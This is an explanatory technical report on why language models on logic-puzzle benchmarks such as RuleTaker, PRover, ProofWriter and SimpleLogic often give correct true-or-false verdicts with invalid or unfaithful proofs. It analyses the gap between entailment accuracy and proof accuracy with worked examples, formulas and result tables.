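# Entailment accuracy versus proof accuracy: why a model can reach the right conclusion through an invalid derivation

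## What the two scores measure, and how a wrong derivation can end in a true conclusion

Entailment accuracy and proof accuracy are two scores for computer systems that reason from stated premises. A tester gives the system some facts and rules, adds a statement, and asks whether the statement follows. Entailment accuracy is the share of problems on which the system's verdict is right. Proof accuracy is the share on which it also writes out a correct derivation. The two scores often don't rise and fall together, even though a proof ought to be the reason for the verdict. Verdicts can stay nearly perfect while most of the proofs are wrong.

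The two scores grew out of work on small logic puzzles in plain English. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) trained a neural network to answer true or false, given a handful of facts and if-then rules. It reached 99% accuracy, but they left open whether it was reasoning, and a true-or-false answer alone gives little evidence either way. Saha, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) therefore built *PRover*, which outputs a proof along with the answer. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) followed with *ProofWriter*, which writes the proof as text.

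### One theory, two derivations

Researchers in this line of work call the facts and rules of a puzzle its theory. Here is one from the ProofWriter paper, with the rules slightly reworded and the paper's own numbering:

- Fact 1: Erin is young.
- Fact 5: Charlie is big.
- Fact 6: Dave is white.
- Fact 16: Charlie is blue.
- Rule 10: anyone young and not kind is big.
- Rule 11: anyone blue is kind.
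- Rule 12: anyone kind is young.
- Rule 18: anyone big and young is quiet.

Is Charlie quiet? Yes, and three steps prove it:

1. Charlie is blue (fact 16), so Charlie is kind (rule 11).
2. Charlie is kind, so Charlie is young (rule 12).
3. Charlie is big (fact 5) and young, so Charlie is quiet (rule 18).

Now a derivation that cites the wrong rule:

1. Charlie is big (fact 5), so Charlie is young (rule 10).
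2. Charlie is big and young, so Charlie is quiet (rule 18).

Every statement about Charlie in this version is true, but rule 10 leads from young and not kind to big, and step 1 applies it backwards. Deleting fact 16 shows why this matters. Nothing in the theory then makes Charlie young, so the conclusion no longer follows. The valid proof fails at its first line, as it should, but the backward derivation is unchanged because it never used that fact.

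Recent language models make the same sort of mistake. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to derive "A and B" from two premises, "B if and only if A" and "B". The proof needed "if B then A", but GPT-5.2 cited the rule that yields "if A then B". Both conditionals follow from the first premise, so the conclusion was still correct. The paper's proof checker accepted the step.

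### Why the conclusion doesn't care

*Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition of entailment: premises entail a conclusion if and only if the conclusion is true under every interpretation that makes all the premises true. This definition does not mention derivations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* also describes a proof-centred account, on which an argument is valid when there is a proof of its conclusion from its premises. In first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "if", "every" and "some"), the same arguments are valid on both accounts.

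Even the proof-centred account requires only that some proof exist, regardless of what a particular person or model wrote down. The three-step proof about Charlie exists whether or not anybody finds it, and a bad derivation doesn't change that. Logicians use the term "argument from fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a statement is false because someone argued for it badly.

Logicians usually call an argument "valid" based on its premises and conclusion alone, so the argument about Charlie is valid whichever derivation accompanies it. A derivation, however, is valid only if each step follows from the premises or from earlier steps.

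Whether a step follows can also depend on how the puzzle treats statements that can't be proved. The closed-world convention, which Clark and colleagues used, treats them as false. The open-world convention, which Tafjord and colleagues added in a second version of the puzzles, treats them as unknown. For example, nothing in the theory proves that Erin is kind. A closed-world reasoner may therefore treat her as not kind, apply rule 10 to get "Erin is big", and then apply rule 18 to conclude that "Erin is quiet" is true. An open-world reasoner can't assume that she is not kind, so the same derivation is invalid at rule 10 and the verdict on "Erin is quiet" is unknown.

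Proof depth is the number of successive rule applications that a conclusion needs. "Charlie is big" has depth 0 because the theory states it outright, and "Charlie is quiet" has depth 3. If a statement has several proofs, Clark and colleagues use the depth of the shallowest. The puzzles are small enough for a program to list every proof, although Tafjord and colleagues report that some questions in their depth-five dataset have more than 3,000 proofs. A program compares the model's proof with these listed proofs, which are called reference proofs or gold proofs.

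### The scores as formulas

For a test of N problems, write A for entailment accuracy and P for proof accuracy:

A = (problems with the right verdict) / N

P = (problems with the right verdict and a proof that matches a reference proof) / N

*FaiRR* (Sanyal, Singh and Ren, 2022) defines the two scores this way. Because P also requires the right verdict, it cannot exceed A, and A − P is the share of problems on which the verdict is right but the proof fails.

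Other papers count differently. Saha and colleagues use "proof accuracy" for the proof alone and "full accuracy" for the proof and verdict together. The distinction made almost no difference in their results, where both scores were 87.1% over 20,192 test questions. *BoardgameQA* (2023), a dataset of puzzles with conflicting rules, scores proofs only where the model gets the label right, so its figure corresponds to P/A. This is much higher than P when A is low, so comparing papers requires checking the denominator first.

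Matching a reference proof is also a stricter test than validity. The match must be exact, so a proof that leaves out one fact scores zero, and so does a sound proof with an extra premise. Saha and colleagues looked at depth-five proofs in which their model had picked the wrong set of facts and rules. In 42% of them, the model had picked only part of the reference set. In another 25%, it had picked the whole set plus something extra, and some of these proofs may still be valid.

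Zheng and colleagues avoid the problem by translating each sentence of a model's reasoning into formal logic and running an automated theorem prover on it. Their method tolerates surplus steps, but it also marks a step correct if the premises entail it, however the model got there, so both steps of the backward derivation about Charlie would pass.

### Four combinations

A verdict can be right or wrong and a derivation valid or invalid, which gives four cases. For "Charlie is quiet" they might look like this:

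| | Valid derivation | Invalid derivation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right verdict** | Blue, so kind, so young; big and young, so quiet. True. | Big, so young (rule 10 backwards); big and young, so quiet. True. |
| **Wrong verdict** | Blue, so kind, so young; big and young, so quiet. False. | Nothing makes Charlie young, so Charlie isn't quiet. False. |

The bottom-left cell, a correct proof with a wrong answer, does occur. Zheng and colleagues describe a puzzle on which OpenAI's GPT-4o derived "Bob is white" through correct steps and then gave the wrong final answer. Such cases seem to be rare, at least for models trained on these puzzles. Saha and colleagues' two proof scores are nearly equal, which means that their model almost never attached a wrong verdict to a correct proof.

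This report is about the top-right cell. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had to judge the statement "Fiona is not big". It argued for "Anne is big" instead, but its verdict was correct because the two statements happened to have the same truth value. They also observe that models often answer "False" when uncertain, which is sometimes correct by coincidence.

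The top-right cell can be large. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), people graded the reasoning behind models' answers to 146 competition mathematics problems. The answer was right on 117 problems (80.1%) and the reasoning was sound on 58 (39.7%). If every sound solution ended in the right answer, then 59 problems, about half of those answered correctly, belong in this cell.

### What length does

A proof is correct only if every step is correct. If each of n steps is right with probability s, independently of the others, the whole proof is right with probability sⁿ. Even with s = 0.98, that probability is about 90% at 5 steps, 67% at 20 and 36% at 50.

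A verdict is one choice among two or three, however long the proof is, so its score involves no such product. Clark and colleagues balanced their questions between true and false, so random guessing averages 50% at any depth. Long puzzles may still be harder to judge, but guessing gives the verdict score a floor that the proof score lacks.

The PRover results show how rough the independence assumption is. At depth five, Saha and colleagues' model got an average of six of the seven links in a proof right. If links failed independently, (6/7)⁷ or about 34% of whole proofs would be correct, but 65.1% were. The errors therefore cluster in the failed proofs, which must have missed nearly three links each on average. This clustering makes the decline gentler than sⁿ, but the share of proofs that were exactly right still fell from 93.2% at depth one to 65.1% at depth five.

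### Valid and faithful are different things

Even when a model gets the verdict right and writes a flawless proof, it may not have reached the verdict that way. Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Faithfulness is separate from whether the answer is right and whether the derivation is valid.

Imagine a model that answers "true" about Charlie because, in its training puzzles, questions about big people usually had that answer, and that then writes out the three-step proof. The proof is valid and unfaithful, a post hoc rationalization. A different model might really have got from "big" to "young" by running rule 10 backwards, and written down exactly that. Its derivation is faithful and invalid. (A later case, on how the model Claude does mental addition, involves a correct explanation of a computation that the model did not perform.)

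Faithfulness depends on how the system connects its proof to its answer, so a reader can't check it from the output alone, as they can a verdict or a step. Tafjord and colleagues built one version of ProofWriter that generates the verdict and proof together, and they concede that such a proof is "a post hoc generated string of symbols" that may not reflect the steps the model would take. *Entailer* (2022) describes a question-answering system that writes and scores a proof for each candidate answer. When the system always picks the answer with the highest-scoring proof, its proofs are by definition faithful explanations of the choice. In a setting where it could pick a different answer, its proofs were not always faithful.

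*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) found that models sometimes give a correct true/false answer first and then write incorrect reasoning, which can't have produced the answer because it came afterward. For Google's Gemma, about 96% of the faulty outputs on true/false questions whose correct answer was "false" combined that answer with wrong reasoning.

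### A check on whether the answer depends on the proof

The two scores do allow one indirect test of faithfulness. Suppose the answer came only from the proof. A correct proof would then always bring the right verdict, and when the proof failed the model would have to guess, with some chance g of being lucky. A share P of problems would get the right verdict through the proof and a share (1 − P)g through luck:

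A = P + (1 − P)g

With balanced true/false questions, g is 1/2, so a model with 40% of its proofs correct should have 70% of its verdicts correct. With three equally common verdicts, g is 1/3, and the same model should score 60%. Solving for g gives g = (A − P)/(1 − P), the share of right verdicts among the problems where the proof failed. If that share is far above what guessing would give, something other than a correct written proof is producing the right verdicts. The source could be a shortcut, meaning a pattern in the puzzles that predicts the answer, or a sound computation that the model never wrote down, and the formula can't distinguish the two.

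It also assumes that a correct proof leads to the right verdict, which looks safe despite the GPT-4o example with Bob. The value of g is less certain, because it depends on the mix of answers and on the model's habits. Zheng and colleagues drew 384 of their test cases from a dataset in which every conclusion is true. A model that defaults to "true" when it can't derive an answer has g = 1 on those cases, without any reasoning or clever shortcut.

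A failed proof may still help a model reach the right answer, and the assumption that it contributes nothing is the one most likely to be wrong. For example, a proof that is missing one fact scores zero but may still lead to the right answer. Similarly, in multiple-choice arithmetic, the study of question formats found a few cases where a slightly wrong calculation led to the right option.

FaiRR gives some idea of how large this effect can be. Sanyal and colleagues designed it to take its verdict from its derivation. It searches its own inferences for the statement or its negation, and answers "unknown" if it finds neither. If every failed proof of a provable statement reached neither, the verdicts would all be wrong and g would be 0. On open-world puzzles of depth five, after training on depths up to three, FaiRR got 79.2% of its verdicts and 68.1% of its proofs right, so g was about 35%.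 Presumably many of the failed proofs were nearly correct and still reached the statement. A g of about a third is therefore compatible with answers that do come from the derivation. On puzzles of the same depth, the one-go version of ProofWriter got 98.9% of its verdicts and 24.4% of its proofs right, giving a g of 98.5%.

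## PRover and ProofWriter: proofs fail at depth five while answers stay right

ProofWriter's 98.9% and 24.4% come from a series of experiments in 2020 and 2021 that were the first to measure both answer accuracy and proof accuracy at each depth. The experiments all used the puzzles that Clark and colleagues had published under the name RuleTaker, also the name of their model.

### The RuleTaker puzzles

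To generate each puzzle, a program draws a random theory of 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules, derives everything that follows from it, and records the proofs. Half of the theories only give people attributes ("Bob is big"). The other half also relate animals to one another ("The rabbit eats the bald eagle"). Simple templates turn the logic into English.

At each depth up to the dataset's limit, the program then picks one derived fact as a question whose answer is "true" and negates a derived fact to make a question whose answer is "false". For example, if "Bob is green" follows in two steps, then "Bob is not green" is a false statement of depth two. An equal number of questions concern facts that can't be derived from the theory. The closed-world convention treats such facts as false, so "Dave is blue" is false and "Dave is not blue" is true. There are five datasets of 100,000 questions each,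 with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5.

The RuleTaker model is a version of RoBERTa, a language model that reads text but doesn't write it, with extra training to output true or false. It trained only on questions of depth three or less, yet it answered 97.6% of depth-five questions correctly. Models could therefore answer questions deeper than those they had trained on before anyone asked them for a proof.

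Clark and colleagues also tested whether those verdicts depended on the right sentences. They took 5,904 provable statements and deleted one sentence at a time from the theory. In 20,746 of the altered puzzles, every proof had needed the missing sentence, so the verdict should have changed from true to false. It changed about 81% of the time, so the model's error rate was about 19%, compared with 0.6% on the unaltered puzzles. A deletion leaves a theory that resembles one in which the statement is provable, and random generation presumably produces few such near misses. A model could therefore do very well on the random puzzles while relying partly on that resemblance.

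### PRover: three modules on one encoder

Saha and colleagues kept RoBERTa as a shared encoder, which turns the theory and the question into vectors, and put three modules on top of it:

- The answer module reads one vector that summarises the whole input, and outputs true or false. It is the same as the RuleTaker model.
- The node module decides, for each fact and rule, whether it belongs in the proof.
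- The edge module decides, for each pair of sentences, whether one feeds into the other.

An optimiser then selects the most probable set of links that forms a connected graph, with no links from fact to fact or from rule to fact. These constraints restrict only the graph's shape, so a graph can satisfy them and still use a rule whose conditions aren't met. Training minimises the sum of the three modules' errors.

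The table gives PRover's results, in per cent, after training on questions up to depth five.

| Depth | Questions | Right verdict | Right set of facts and rules | Right proof and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,299 | 100 | 98.6 | 98.4 |
| 1 | 4,434 | 99.0 | 93.3 | 93.1 |
| 2 | 2,915 | 98.8 | 85.9 | 84.8 |
| 3 | 2,396 | 99.1 | 82.3 | 80.5 |
| 4 | 2,134 | 98.8 | 77.7 | 72.4 |
| 5 | 2,003 | 99.3 | 76.0 | 65.1 |
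| All | 20,192 | 99.3 | 89.2 | 87.1 |

Verdict accuracy stays flat as depth increases, but proof accuracy falls by a third. The overall scores in the bottom row show little of this drop because questions of depth zero and one make up 53% of the test.

PRover also learned to give correct verdicts much faster than correct proofs. With 10,000 training questions, it got 87.1% of verdicts and 42.7% of proofs right. With 30,000, it got 97.8% and 72.4%.

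### Did PRover's answers come from its proofs?

If PRover guessed at random between true and false whenever its proof failed, the dependence check predicts that it would get 0.651 + 0.349 × 0.5, or about 83%, of its depth-five verdicts right. It actually got 99.3% right, which means it gave the right verdict on 98% of the questions where its proof failed.

A coin toss is too weak a baseline here, though. Clark and colleagues trained one model only on depth-zero questions, and it learned to assume that any fact the theory doesn't state is false. It got 11.2% of the depth-five questions right. The opposite rule, assuming that every unstated fact is true, would have scored 88.8%, because nearly all questions at that depth concern facts that can be derived. That rule would fail badly on unprovable statements, so a model would need some way to recognise the derivable ones, but it wouldn't need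 a proof. With 88.8% in place of 50%, the expected verdict score rises from 83% to 96%. PRover still beats that, but by a much smaller margin.

PRover's answer module doesn't receive the output of the node and edge modules, so the printed proof can't have produced the verdict. This is better evidence than the arithmetic. Removing both proof modules lowered verdict accuracy only from 99.3% to 99.2%. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that another design could predict the answer from the proof. They cite their two nearly equal proof scores as evidence that PRover's answers and proofs agree, but with only 0.7% of verdicts wrong, the scores could hardly have differed.

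None of this means that learning proofs was irrelevant to the verdicts. The modules share an encoder, and training on proofs changes it. When Saha and colleagues trained PRover only on depth-zero questions and tested it on all depths, it got 68.7% of verdicts right, against 53.5% for the RuleTaker model. Nor does the gap show that PRover used a shortcut, since the proof modules may have failed to read off a sound derivation in the encoder. (A later case, SimpleLogic, examines how a model can find answers without one.)

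In *Probabilistic Graph Reasoning for Natural Proof Generation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) objected that the proof plays no explicit part in PRover's answer. Their system, PRobr, first predicts the proof's facts, rules and links, then chooses the answer that best fits them. Yet the gap remained at depth five, where PRobr got 72.2% of its proofs and 100% of its answers right. This may be partly because PRobr's score for each answer also includes a term that comes directly from the encoder's summary of the input, so the answer doesn't depend on the proof alone. A nearly correct proof may also be enough to favour the right answer.

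### ProofWriter: all at once or one step at a time

Tafjord and colleagues replaced the modules with T5, a language model that reads one text and writes another. They used it in two ways.

The All-At-Once version of ProofWriter reads the theory and the question, then writes the answer followed by the whole proof as a single string. The proof runs backwards from the conclusion. For "Charlie is quiet", it starts with rule 18, then gives fact 5 and the sub-proof that Charlie is young. T5 writes from left to right, so the answer is fixed before the proof begins, and the written proof can't have led to it. T5 could still have worked out the proof internally beforehand.

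Tafjord and colleagues trained the Iterative version to read a theory and output one new conclusion that follows by a single rule, along with the facts and rule it used. A loop adds the conclusion to the theory and runs the model again. In Charlie's puzzle, it might first produce "Charlie is kind", then "Charlie is young", then "Charlie is quiet". When the model outputs "None", the loop stops and a program checks the conclusions for the statement in question or its negation. The answer is true if the program finds the statement, false if it finds the negation, and, in the open-world version, unknown if it finds neither. The program assembles the proof from the recorded steps.

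When training covered depth five, All-At-Once got 99.3% of verdicts and 86.4% of proofs right at that depth, far better than PRover on the same questions. The large gap between verdict and proof accuracy appeared when training stopped at depth three. The next table shows those results for the open-world puzzles as verdict / proof percentages. T5-large has 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and T5-11B has 11 billion.

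| Depth | All-At-Once, T5-large | All-At-Once, T5-11B | Iterative, T5-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 97.4 / 97.4 | 99.4 / 99.4 | 99.9 / 99.9 |
| 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 1 | 99.9 / 99.3 | 99.9 / 99.8 | 99.3 / 97.8 |
| 2 | 99.7 / 97.6 | 99.8 / 98.8 | 99.7 / 97.3 |
| 3 | 99.7 / 91.2 | 99.8 / 94.5 | 99.2 / 97.1 |
| 4 | 99.5 / 46.9 | 99.3 / 71.4 | 99.1 / 96.5 |
| 5 | 98.9 / 24.4 | 93.7 / 35.1 | 98.8 / 86.4 |
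| All | 98.7 / 85.6 | 99.0 / 90.2 | 99.6 / 97.6 |

For the smaller All-At-Once model, proof accuracy halves between depths three and four and halves again at depth five, while answer accuracy falls by less than a point. Sanyal and colleagues, who built FaiRR, took the drop at depth five as a sign that the answer and the proof don't depend on the same reasoning.

The overall proof score in the bottom row, 85.6%, is again misleading, because the score on the hardest tenth of the test is 24.4%. About 8,000 of the 20,000 test questions are unprovable, and the correct "proof" for those is the word "None", so a model that gets the answer right also gets the proof right. Another 2,000 need only a lookup. Half of the test can therefore show little or no gap between answer accuracy and proof accuracy.

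At depth five, the larger of the two All-At-Once models got fewer verdicts right than the smaller one (93.7% against 98.9%) but more proofs right (35.1% against 24.4%). Both gaps were wider on the closed-world puzzles, where the larger model scored 72.9% against 92.3% on verdicts and 27.4% against 12.4% on proofs. If verdicts depended on written proofs, the model with better proofs should have had better verdicts. The larger model may have more often treated a statement as unprovable when it couldn't find a proof, which would bring its verdicts closer to its proofs, but this is a guess based on only two models.

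Depth alone doesn't make the proofs fail. When Tafjord and colleagues trained the 11B All-At-Once model on open-world puzzles up to depth five, it got 100% of depth-five verdicts and 91.4% of proofs right. So the model can write proofs of that length. It doesn't learn to do so from shorter ones, although its accuracy on verdicts carries over to deeper puzzles much better.

Answer accuracy can also fall on much deeper problems. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested general-purpose models on true-or-false questions in Prolog, a logic programming language. Most models' accuracy fell sharply after depth 10, and several approached the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed highly accurate until depth 16, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ended near chance at depth 22.

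### What the Iterative version says about the dependence check

The Iterative version derives its verdict from its proof by construction, so Tafjord and colleagues call its proofs faithful. Yet at depth five its verdicts are also more accurate than its proofs, at 98.8% against 86.4%. It gave the right verdict on 91% of the questions where its proof failed. The figure is 90% for the 11B All-At-Once model, which gives its verdict before its proof.

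The dependence check thus has a serious weakness. It gives almost the same result, a high rate of right verdicts after failed proofs, for a system whose answers come from its derivations and for one whose answers can't come from its written proofs. We can tell them apart only by knowing how each system works.

In a separate test on theories from the depth-five dataset, the Iterative model produced exactly the right set of conclusions for 94.8% of the theories. Most of the errors in its proofs are therefore probably citation errors, where the model adds a true conclusion to the theory but records the wrong fact or rule for it. Later steps can still build on that conclusion, so the final answer can be right even when the proof is wrong.

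The Iterative version is reliable, but it derives everything it can, including facts irrelevant to the question. The growing theory can exceed the 512 tokens (word fragments) that T5 reads by default.

### Asking the model about its own steps

All-At-Once proofs offer no such guarantee, so Tafjord and colleagues devised a partial substitute. If a proof contained the step "fact 2, fact 3 and rule 4 give this conclusion", they gave the model only those three sentences and checked whether it judged the conclusion true. A proof counted as verified if every step passed this check. Models almost never fail on one-step puzzles without distracting sentences, so a failed check is evidence that the step is wrong, though not proof.

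The 11B model trained to depth three on open-world puzzles verified nearly all of its correct proofs at the depths covered in training. At depth three, 94.5% of its proofs were correct and 94.3% were both correct and verified. These figures fell to 71.4% and 66.1% at depth four, and to 35.1% and 16.4% at depth five, where the model failed to verify more than half of its correct proofs.

A proof scored as correct can still fail the step test because the scoring ignores intermediate conclusions. Tafjord and colleagues left them out to compare ProofWriter with PRover, which doesn't write them. A proof could therefore cite the right facts and rules in the right arrangement and count as correct despite a false statement halfway through, which the step test would catch. Training up to depth five nearly removed the problem, with 91.4% of depth-five proofs correct and 90.8% also verified.

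When a model passes the test, its answers to separate questions agree with its proof. The model may still not have gone through the proof's steps when it first answered, because a post hoc rationalization made of sound steps would also pass.

### Is exact matching too strict?

If exact matching rejected many sound proofs at depth five, the gap would be partly an artefact of scoring.

A model could be marked wrong for finding a different proof from the reference. Saha and colleagues addressed this by giving credit for matching any of the reference proofs. Tafjord and colleagues adopted the same metric, so the questions with more than 3,000 proofs are less of a problem than they sound, because a model can match any one of them. Sun and colleagues define their score as a match with "the gold proof" and compare it directly with PRover's.

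*multiPRover* (Saha, Yadav and Bansal, 2021) describes a system that generates several proofs per question. The paper scores it on how many of its proofs are right and how many of the reference proofs it finds, and the strictest score requires every proof. Most questions have only one reference proof. The paper reports more than one for 7.2% of questions at depth zero, rising to 23.1% at depth five. PRover failed on 34.9% of depth-five questions. Even if it had failed on every question with several proofs, and only because of the scoring, it would still have failed on single-proof questions making up about 12% of the depth-five total.

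Extra links are a better reason for doubt, because a sound proof that includes them can be marked wrong. Saha and colleagues report that 35% of the wrong sets of links at that depth contained the whole reference set plus extra links. Accepting all of these would raise proof accuracy from 65.1% to about 77%, still 22 points below answer accuracy. The other wrong sets lack at least one link from the reference proof.

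The objection is even weaker for ProofWriter. The 11B All-At-Once model scored 35.1% at depth five after training to depth three, and 91.4% after training to depth five. The scoring and test questions were the same in both cases, so strict scoring can hardly explain the difference. The scoring was also too lenient in one respect, because it ignored intermediate conclusions.

In *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, Yang, Deng and Chen (2022) warn that proof scores on EntailmentBank may exaggerate the difficulty of long proofs, because long proofs are especially likely to have valid alternatives. EntailmentBank contains 1,840 expert-written proofs about science facts. Each item has one reference proof, and the scoring makes no allowance for others. On RuleTaker, Yang, Deng and Chen used PRover's metric and went no deeper than depth three, so their results don't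 bear directly on the collapse at depth five.

NLProofS generates a proof step by step. A separately trained verifier scores the validity of each step, and a search looks for the proof whose weakest step scores highest. To answer a RuleTaker question, NLProofS tries to prove both the statement and its negation, and a simple classifier compares the two scores. At depth three, NLProofS got 96.4% of verdicts and 95.1% of proofs right.

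Without the verifier's scores, the gap reversed. Over all depths up to three, 91.4% of proofs were right but only 67.0% of answers. Yang and colleagues explain that the proof generator was trained only on valid steps, so it could also give high scores to proofs of false statements. Here the answers did depend on the proofs, and answer accuracy fell because the system couldn't reliably distinguish valid proofs from invalid ones.

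Yang and colleagues also checked proof steps by hand, so that valid steps would not be counted as wrong for differing from the reference proof. They sampled 100 steps from each system on EntailmentBank. They judged 77% of the steps from NLProofS valid, compared with 43% of those from EntailmentWriter, an earlier system that writes the whole proof at once.

One of their examples suggests how such steps arise. EntailmentWriter had to prove that the next new moon will occur on June 30. It concluded that the next new moon will occur "28 days after June 2" from the premises that a new moon is a phase of the moon and that a phase recurs after 28 days, although neither premise mentions June. The system had the target statement in its input and apparently worked backwards from it. All-At-Once ProofWriter also has the target in its input when it writes a proof, whereas the Iterative version derives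 its conclusions without the question in its input.

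## SimpleLogic: a model that learned the statistics of logic puzzles

The PRover and ProofWriter experiments leave open what a model computes when it reaches the right verdict without a correct proof. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this question in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, using puzzles much like RuleTaker's and a network that answered only true or false. Clark and colleagues had presented RuleTaker as "the first demonstration" that transformers, the type of neural network behind these language models, can reason with rules stated in English. Zhang and colleagues' transformer answered nearly every test question correctly, but they concluded that it had learned which puzzles tend to have the answer "true" and had not learned to reason.

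### One set of puzzles, two ways of sampling it

Every SimpleLogic puzzle asks whether some adjective applies to Alice. A puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives and has up to four times as many rules as adjectives. Each rule has one to three conditions, and no rule contains "not". Under the closed-world convention, any statement that can't be proved counts as false. Proof depth ranges from 0 to 6.

In one published example, Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, and the question is whether she is dull. She is, because lonely people are tame, tame people are friendly, and friendly people are dull. The proof needs only these three of the theory's 66 rules.

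Zhang and colleagues generated puzzles in two ways:

- Rule-Priority (RP) sampling draws the facts, rules and question at random, then works out the answer.
- Label-Priority (LP) sampling starts from the answers. It marks each adjective as true or false, then draws random facts and rules that agree with the marks.

Either method can produce any SimpleLogic puzzle, but some puzzles are much more common under one than under the other. The correct procedure for both is forward chaining, which means applying every rule whose conditions hold, adding the conclusions to the facts, and repeating until nothing new appears.

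### The network had room for the right procedure

The network was BERT, which, like RoBERTa, reads text but doesn't write it. To rule out the possibility that BERT was simply too small for the task, Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that it performs forward chaining. The first layer parses the sentences, and each later layer carries out one round of deduction:

1. BERT's attention mechanism, which moves information between positions in the text, looks up each condition of each rule. It returns a value between 0.8 and 1 for a condition that already has a proof, and between 0 and 0.2 for one that doesn't.
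2. The layer adds up the three values for each rule. Three proved conditions give at least 2.4, while two proved and one unproved give at most 2.2. A cutoff between these sums marks the conclusion as proved only when all the conditions hold. Rules with fewer than three conditions get dummy ones that are always true.

With n layers, this construction solves every puzzle that needs at most n − 2 steps. The standard 12-layer BERT can therefore solve puzzles of up to ten steps, and the hand-built version scored 100%. This proves that suitable weights exist, though training may not find them.

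### What training found

Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 puzzles with each method and trained one BERT model on each set. The table shows the two models' percentage accuracy on new puzzles.

| Depth | RP-trained model on RP | RP-trained model on LP | LP-trained model on LP | LP-trained model on RP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100 | 97.3 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100 | 66.9 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 |
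| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 |

Each model did very well on its own kind of puzzle. On the other kind, the RP model's accuracy fell to 57.3% at depth six, and the LP model's was close to chance after only two steps. Training on a mixture of RP and LP didn't solve the problem. That model got 95.6% of depth-six puzzles right on the mixture, but only 55.2% on a variant of LP with more alternative proofs.

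### Counting rules instead of using them

One pattern BERT could have learned is that puzzles with more rules are more likely to have the answer "true", because extra rules can only add to what is provable. The answer is "true" for 49.9% of RP puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. In the puzzle about dull Alice, the 66 rules prove 23 of the 27 adjectives, so answering "true" to every possible question about it would be right 85% of the time.

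A smaller puzzle makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose there are four adjectives (kind, calm, tall and wise), Alice is kind, and the question is whether she is wise. If every rule has a single condition, there are 12 possible rules. Now draw some of them at random:

- With one rule, only "if kind, then wise" proves the statement, so the answer is "true" in 1 case out of 12, or 8%.
- With three rules, it is "true" in 75 of the 220 possible theories, or 34%.
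- With six rules, it is "true" in 733 of 924, or 79%.

On an equal mix of three-rule and six-rule puzzles, a model could be right 73% of the time by answering "true" when there are six rules and "false" when there are three, without using the content of any rule. Training reinforces whatever lowers the error, and counting rules is much easier to learn than forward chaining.

We can remove this feature by keeping only the three-rule puzzles and discarding puzzles whose answer is "false" until half of the answers are "true". Counting rules then no longer helps, but a model could still check whether any rule ends in "then wise". Every true puzzle has such a rule and 58% of the false ones don't, so this check alone gets 79% of the answers right, even though it ignores whether the rule's condition holds.

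Zhang and colleagues did something similar with the real puzzles, discarding RP puzzles until the number of rules, up to 80, carried no information about the answer. At depth six, the original RP model scored 95.5% on ordinary puzzles and 88.3% on these balanced ones. The balanced puzzles seem to be somewhat harder in themselves, because even a model trained on them scored lower on them (94.4%) than on ordinary ones (97.0%). The original model's drop was nearly three times as large, so it probably did use the number of rules, but Zhang and colleagues go too far when they argue that only this can explain the drop.

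Training on balanced puzzles also raised depth-six accuracy on LP from 57.3% to 68.1%. The rule count therefore accounted for part of the failure, but most of the failure remained.

Removing more features at once quickly increases the number of puzzles the generator has to produce. If a share p of a group of puzzles is true, with p above one half, balancing the group means keeping all the false puzzles and an equal number of true ones. That is a fraction 2(1 − p) of the group, so the generator has to produce 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many puzzles. Of the RP puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% are true, which requires between five and six times as many. If the rules must also have a certain average length, 97.5% are true, which requires 20 times as many. If the number of rules must also be 58, 99.1% are true, which requires about 56 times as many.

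### Why a shortcut helps with the verdict and not the proof

Counting rules takes the same effort whether the proof has one step or six. A model that relies on features like the rule count can therefore stay accurate on deeper proofs, as long as those features still predict the answer at those depths.

A proof has to name particular rules, and the counts don't identify them. In the four-adjective puzzle, "if kind, then calm" and "if calm, then wise" prove that Alice is wise. So do "if kind, then tall" and "if tall, then wise". Both theories have one fact and two rules, and in both a single rule ends in "wise". A model given only these counts would give the right verdict on both but couldn't determine which proof to write.

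This could explain the gap seen in PRover and the All-At-Once ProofWriter, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test those systems. ProofWriter's tests on puzzles deeper than its training examples wouldn't have ruled this out, because they changed the depth but kept the same puzzle generator.

Changing the sampling method exposes shortcuts because it changes how the features correlate with the answer. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) measured these correlations in its own RP and LP puzzles. The number of facts had a correlation with the answer "true" of 0.12 on RP and −0.17 on LP, while the ratio of rules to facts had a correlation of −0.14 on RP and 0.44 on LP. A model that learned either pattern from RP would be biased toward the wrong answer on LP, whereas forward chaining works equally well on both.

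### Does failure to transfer mean no reasoning?

A network that had learned forward chaining would have passed both tests, so BERT hadn't learned it. BERT may still have done some reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, applies the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on a given occasion. Failing a test is a failure of performance, which doesn't prove that the competence is missing. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) adds that anyone who defends the model's competence needs a better explanation of the failure than a lack of competence.

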